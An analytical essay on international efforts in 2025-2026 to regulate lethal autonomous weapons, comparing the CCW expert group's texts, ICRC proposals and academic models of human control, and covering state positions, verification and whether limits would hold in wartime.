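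A limit strict enough for one mission can be unworkable for another. Suppose a treaty limited an autonomous weapon's search to 4 square kilometres, and the weapon wrongly identified 1 per cent of the civilian trucks it examined as targets. In farmland with one civilian truck for every two square kilometres, the chance of at least one false match would be about 2 per cent. In a town with 50 trucks per square kilometre, it would be 86 per cent. Reducing the town's risk to one in a thousand would require limiting the search to a circle about 50 metres across, which would be useless for finding a submarine. Negotiators have therefore mostly preferred limits that the user sets for each mission, but this leaves the user to judge whether the limits are tight enough.

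### What the expert group agreed

The group's definition covers any system "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its human operator. Before the group adopted it, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the designers' purpose doesn't matter, according to a UN transcript. A drone that can fly with or without a pilot, like Ukraine's Bumblebee, therefore seems to count even while a pilot is steering it. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen themselves, much as under the American directive.

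The definition is looser about which components belong to the weapon. The December 2025 draft required them to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari doubts the chair's view that the two phrases mean the same. In a network of sensors and launchers, different sensors may find the target on different days, so nobody can say in advance which parts make up the weapon. This complicates any limit on duration, because the time could be counted from when a distant sensor begins to search or from when the missile launches.

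The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained two main prohibitions on use. The first covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. The second covers any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". This second prohibition, which was still in the text on the day of adoption, is the one that varies with the mission. It might allow a radar-hunting munition over open sea but prohibit it over a city where radars stand next to blocks of flats.

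The second prohibition applies most clearly to a commander who has no idea how many civilian trucks are in a search area and so cannot anticipate what a truck-hunting weapon will do there. But a commander who knows the number can anticipate the effects quite well and still face a 39 per cent chance of a false match, as in the earlier example of a 100-square-kilometre search. The draft contains no figure for judging whether that risk is acceptable.

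The December draft also required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked states whether such control always requires a person to oversee target selection and the attack directly, or whether it can sometimes be exercised earlier, before the weapon starts selecting targets. Italy's delegate later described control under the final text as "exercised directly or indirectly", so a decision about area and time made before launch can apparently count as control.

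The draft then listed measures that states "should" take:

- **Scale.** Users should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself.
- **Changes of mission.** The weapon should not be able to alter its mission significantly without a person, including by learning during use.
- **Ending the attack.** A person should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it should destroy or disable itself.
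- **Place and target.** The weapon should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

The limits on target type, area and duration apply to the factors that determine the number of false matches. A cap on the number of attacks, by contrast, limits the harm even if the commander's estimates are wrong. If a faulty target profile matches every bus, for example, a weapon limited to one strike can destroy only one.

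The effect of these rules depends on details of their wording. A drone that finds no tanks and switches to trucks has plainly changed its mission significantly, but it is unclear whether one that extends its search by five minutes has. The "and/or" means that a drone with no radio link could comply by carrying a self-destruct device. Under a literal reading, even the Russian Molniya would comply, although its device is not there to protect civilians.

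### What the final text lost

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, and all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to the law of war, while earlier drafts covered international law in general.

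Of the terms dropped from the text, "reliability" is the most serious loss for anyone who wants a safety margin. According to the chair's explanation in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations had objected that such terms have no agreed meaning in the law of war. The objection is fair as a point about law, but engineers can measure reliability, and a state can now follow the text without establishing an error rate. The report still calls for measures that let people understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances.

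The chair also removed a paragraph against states making, buying, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. The paragraph sounded like a treaty to some delegations if it used "shall", but using "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. No wording could satisfy both concerns, so the chair left the matter to possible future negotiations.

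The rule on changes of mission seems to have been dropped at the end. On the day of adoption, Türkiye's delegate still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters, and said it did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised. The next week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed the limits on scale as missing, which suggests that these survived in some form. Panama regretted that the report lacked some guidance on applying human control in practice.

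### The Red Cross: two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC has proposed since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons everywhere if the user cannot sufficiently predict their effects or if they target people. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons within limits on the target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The ICRC would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require a person to be able to supervise them and step in.

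The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed two additions to the group's text. One would prohibit developing or using a weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Earlier versions of the text included this second restriction, and the ICRC objected that the July draft had dropped it.

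The reason is that other targets can change status before the strike, as when a civilian bus that has carried soldiers returns to ordinary service. Better image recognition would not help, because the bus looks the same in either use.

The paper adds two practical reasons to the legal and moral case for banning autonomous weapons that target people. Police might adopt these weapons, even though human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might obtain them. Both dangers lie partly outside armed conflict, so rules limited to the law of war do little about them.

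Anyone can apply the ban on targeting people by reading the target profile, but applying the ban on unpredictable weapons requires evidence about how a weapon behaves in a given place. No weapon is perfectly predictable, so somebody must also decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

### Strong human control unless states agree otherwise

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the control required should depend on the weapon and the mission. But because nobody knows well enough how autonomous weapons will behave in battle, they would require the stricter forms of control by default. States could loosen these requirements only for missions they list in an international agreement.

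The proposed rules give humans three roles, which every exception must preserve. A person must be able to act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an indiscriminate attack. A person must also be in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is unlawful. Finally, a moral agent, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

In the strict forms of control, a person picks the target or chooses among targets that software suggests. Automatic fire at missiles approaching a ship is an obvious candidate for the list of exceptions, because a person cannot approve each shot in time but can still decide when to switch the gun on.

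This model differs from the ICRC's mainly in how it treats missions nobody has considered. The ICRC's rules would allow a new kind of attack on military equipment if the user sets adequate limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's would forbid it until states agree that it is safe. Their rule makes more sense where a mistake would be grave and the evidence is thin. Where the danger is small, however, an army would have to wait for states to agree before using a harmless system.

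### Three schemes, four missions

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has tried to move the debate from definitions to cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects realistic situations in which armed forces could attack targets with autonomous weapons. According to UNODA (2026), the institute ran four morning workshops during the final session, where delegates worked through some of these situations using questions about the law of war. The situations included wars between states and wars within a state.

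Four missions of the kinds described in earlier sections show how the proposals differ:

| Mission | Expert group's final text | Red Cross | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires automatically at missiles over open sea | Allowed if the user can anticipate and limit the effects | Allowed, with supervision | Needs a listed exception, which states would probably grant |
| A munition searches for air-defence radars for two hours | Same test | Allowed within strict limits, away from civilians | Forbidden unless states list it |
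| A drone searches for civilian trucks that an army has taken over | Same test | Forbidden, because the trucks are not military by nature | Forbidden unless states list it |
| Drones without a link search a trench for soldiers | Same test | Forbidden | Forbidden, and hard to list as an exception |

All three schemes can allow the first mission. They differ on the second, where the radar is military by nature but the weapon cannot detect whether civilians live beside it. The ICRC would confine the search to places without civilians. An air force could object that important radars often protect cities, so this rule would forbid many of the attacks the air force most wants to make. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have states settle that argument before anyone launches the weapon.

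The truck example shows what the final text gave up. A commander who has watched a road for a day and seen only soldiers could conclude that a 20-minute search is lawful, and might be right. The Red Cross rule would still forbid that attack. It would forbid some safe attacks because it doesn't depend on the commander's confidence, and commanders have been wrong about targets far easier to check than a moving truck.

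In the **trench** case, the final text relies entirely on the existing law of war. A lawyer could argue that nobody can anticipate the effects of such an attack, because nobody can know who will surrender. An army that had just checked the position and timed all its drones to strike together could argue that it can anticipate them. The December draft came closer to an answer because it said states "should" confine such weapons to military "objects", which would rule out targeting people, but it did not require this.

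### What governments want

**The United States** praised the September report at the preparatory meeting and said the group had found a flexible definition that was neither too broad nor too narrow. It said that the group had run out of time on some issues and that drafting an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work. It wanted several more years of work on how the existing law of war applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice to help the group keep up with rapid changes in technology and state practice. At the review conference in November, it preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty bans, according to the legal news service Jurist. Its own directive already sets different approval requirements for different missions, so a voluntary text would place little new burden on it.

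**Russia** told the same preparatory meeting that international law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. A weapon that turns away from civilians could do that, but the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July apparently had no such function.

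**China** said it supports developing rules within the convention and wants a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, adding a stop command would keep it legal. China could then support a ban that doesn't cover most of the weapons armies want.

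**Ukraine's** own rules show its position more clearly than the debate in Geneva does. They forbid autonomous final attacks on people, though officials have discussed relaxing them. The strongest military reason to do so is jamming, which stops many of Ukraine's piloted drones. Ukraine also has reason to be wary of any limit that it would follow but Russia would not.

States that want a treaty argue that the existing rules were not written with automated targeting in mind. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leading group. Austria warned that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently, and that technology is moving too fast for another round of discussion. South Africa added that ten years of talks justified starting negotiations, but it opposed moving the subject outside the convention because splitting the talks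 between several forums could deepen divisions. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and non-binding parts.

Support for negotiations grew during the year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 supporting states in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. The coalition counted 98 by the November conference, but this included states that were only "open to" a binding instrument, so part of the increase may come from the wider category.

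Some governments belong to neither camp. India wants any rules to leave room for research and for states in different security situations. France was willing to accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to settle for less to keep every state in the talks.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not override objections. Jurist reports that the review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, mainly because the United States and Russia opposed one. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

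The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended this as a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. The group's task has expanded from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But leaving its legal force open affects the drafting. Governments will resist precise limits if they fear the text may become binding. If they expect a voluntary framework, they can accept such limits and later ignore them.

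### Can anyone check from outside?

A treaty that limits how a weapon is used is harder to verify than one that bans the weapon. Inspectors can count missile silos or look for stocks of mines, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone in a warehouse whether its user will let it search for 20 minutes or six hours, or whether its next target profile will describe tanks or people. An engineer can change either setting in software within minutes. After a strike, inspectors can seldom tell from the crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

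One reply is that the law of war has always contained rules that don't rely on inspection. Nobody can inspect a commander's judgement of proportionality in advance, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, also part of the CCW, has no inspection system. Such rules still influence training, purchasing and the advice of military lawyers. This is a good reply for armed forces that want to obey the law, but the rules offer little protection against a government that doesn't.

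Designers can also build some limits into the hardware, where a small battery, a timer on a separate circuit or a light warhead leaves physical evidence. If a treaty let a drone operate autonomously for 20 minutes after launch, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour could travel at most 60 kilometres in that time. A strike 200 kilometres from its launch site would be evidence that it had broken the limit. Distance is weaker evidence if the clock starts only when the drone begins its search, or if a larger aircraft carried it most of the way.

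In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each use of force and give an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but it would expose any alteration if investigators later obtained the record. A state could still refuse to open the record or invent its contents before sealing it. The method mainly prevents a government from changing its account after learning what investigators have found.

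Wreckage is a less orderly source of evidence, but investigators can use it without anyone's permission. Suppose the other side recovers readable data from one autonomous weapon in a hundred. If an army breaks the rule ten times, the chance of recovering readable data from at least one of those weapons is about 10 per cent. If it breaks the rule 300 times, the chance is 95 per cent. Outsiders will therefore miss most isolated violations but will probably discover a policy of breaking the rule. The calculation assumes that recoveries are independent and that the data stays readable. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia were lucky that Russia had not encrypted the data they recovered.

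### Do limits survive a war?

States may abandon a rule in wartime even if they meant to keep it. A 1936 agreement required submarines to put a merchant ship's crew and passengers in a place of safety before sinking the ship. To comply, a submarine usually had to surface, and the merchant ship's guns or an aircraft could then sink it. Germany had accepted the rule but abandoned it early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

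Experience with drones suggests that such rules may be hard to maintain. Requiring a person to approve each target makes the attacker depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. Ukraine's ban on autonomous final attacks did not prevent the test near Bakhmut. Limits can also loosen gradually. A unit that finds nothing in 20 minutes may ask for 40, and a commander who has approved 40 without an accident has little reason to refuse an hour, even though a run of lucky missions is weak evidence that the weapon is safe.

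Countries at war do keep to some limits on weapons. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield, because each expected retaliation and gas gave an army on the move only a modest advantage. Autonomy is harder to limit because it offers a larger advantage, as a drone that can operate despite jamming may be as useful as several that can't. Countries are most likely to limit autonomous attacks on people, since soldiers on both sides would benefit from being able to surrender, and less likely to limit attacks on vehicles.

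Supporters of mission-based rules can answer that armies would have less reason to break a treaty with flexible limits than a complete ban. Such a treaty could allow automatic missile defence, for example, and let a drone finish an attack on the target its pilot marked. Clear limits are also harder to explain away under pressure than vague ones. An officer can easily persuade himself that control is still "context-appropriate", but not that a weapon aimed at people complies with a rule against targeting them.

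A state that withdraws from the convention stays bound by it for a year, or until the war is over if it is at war when the year ends. This offers some protection against withdrawal, but only if governments respect the rule. The Mine Ban Treaty has a similar clause, yet Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war with Russia.

No army can add to Amoroso and Tamburrini's list of exceptions on its own, which is a particular strength in wartime but also the list's main weakness. If changing the list required consensus, as decisions under the CCW do, Ukraine would need Russia's agreement before using a new automatic defence against Russian drones. A majority vote would avoid this problem, but the major military powers would be much less likely to join a treaty that allowed one.

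Physical limits work without anyone's agreement. If a factory seals a 20-minute timer into each drone, a unit at the front cannot quietly extend the search to an hour. Soldiers in Ukraine's brigade workshops can modify equipment quickly, so a determined unit might still get round the seal. But it would have to open every drone, and investigators could find the altered timers.
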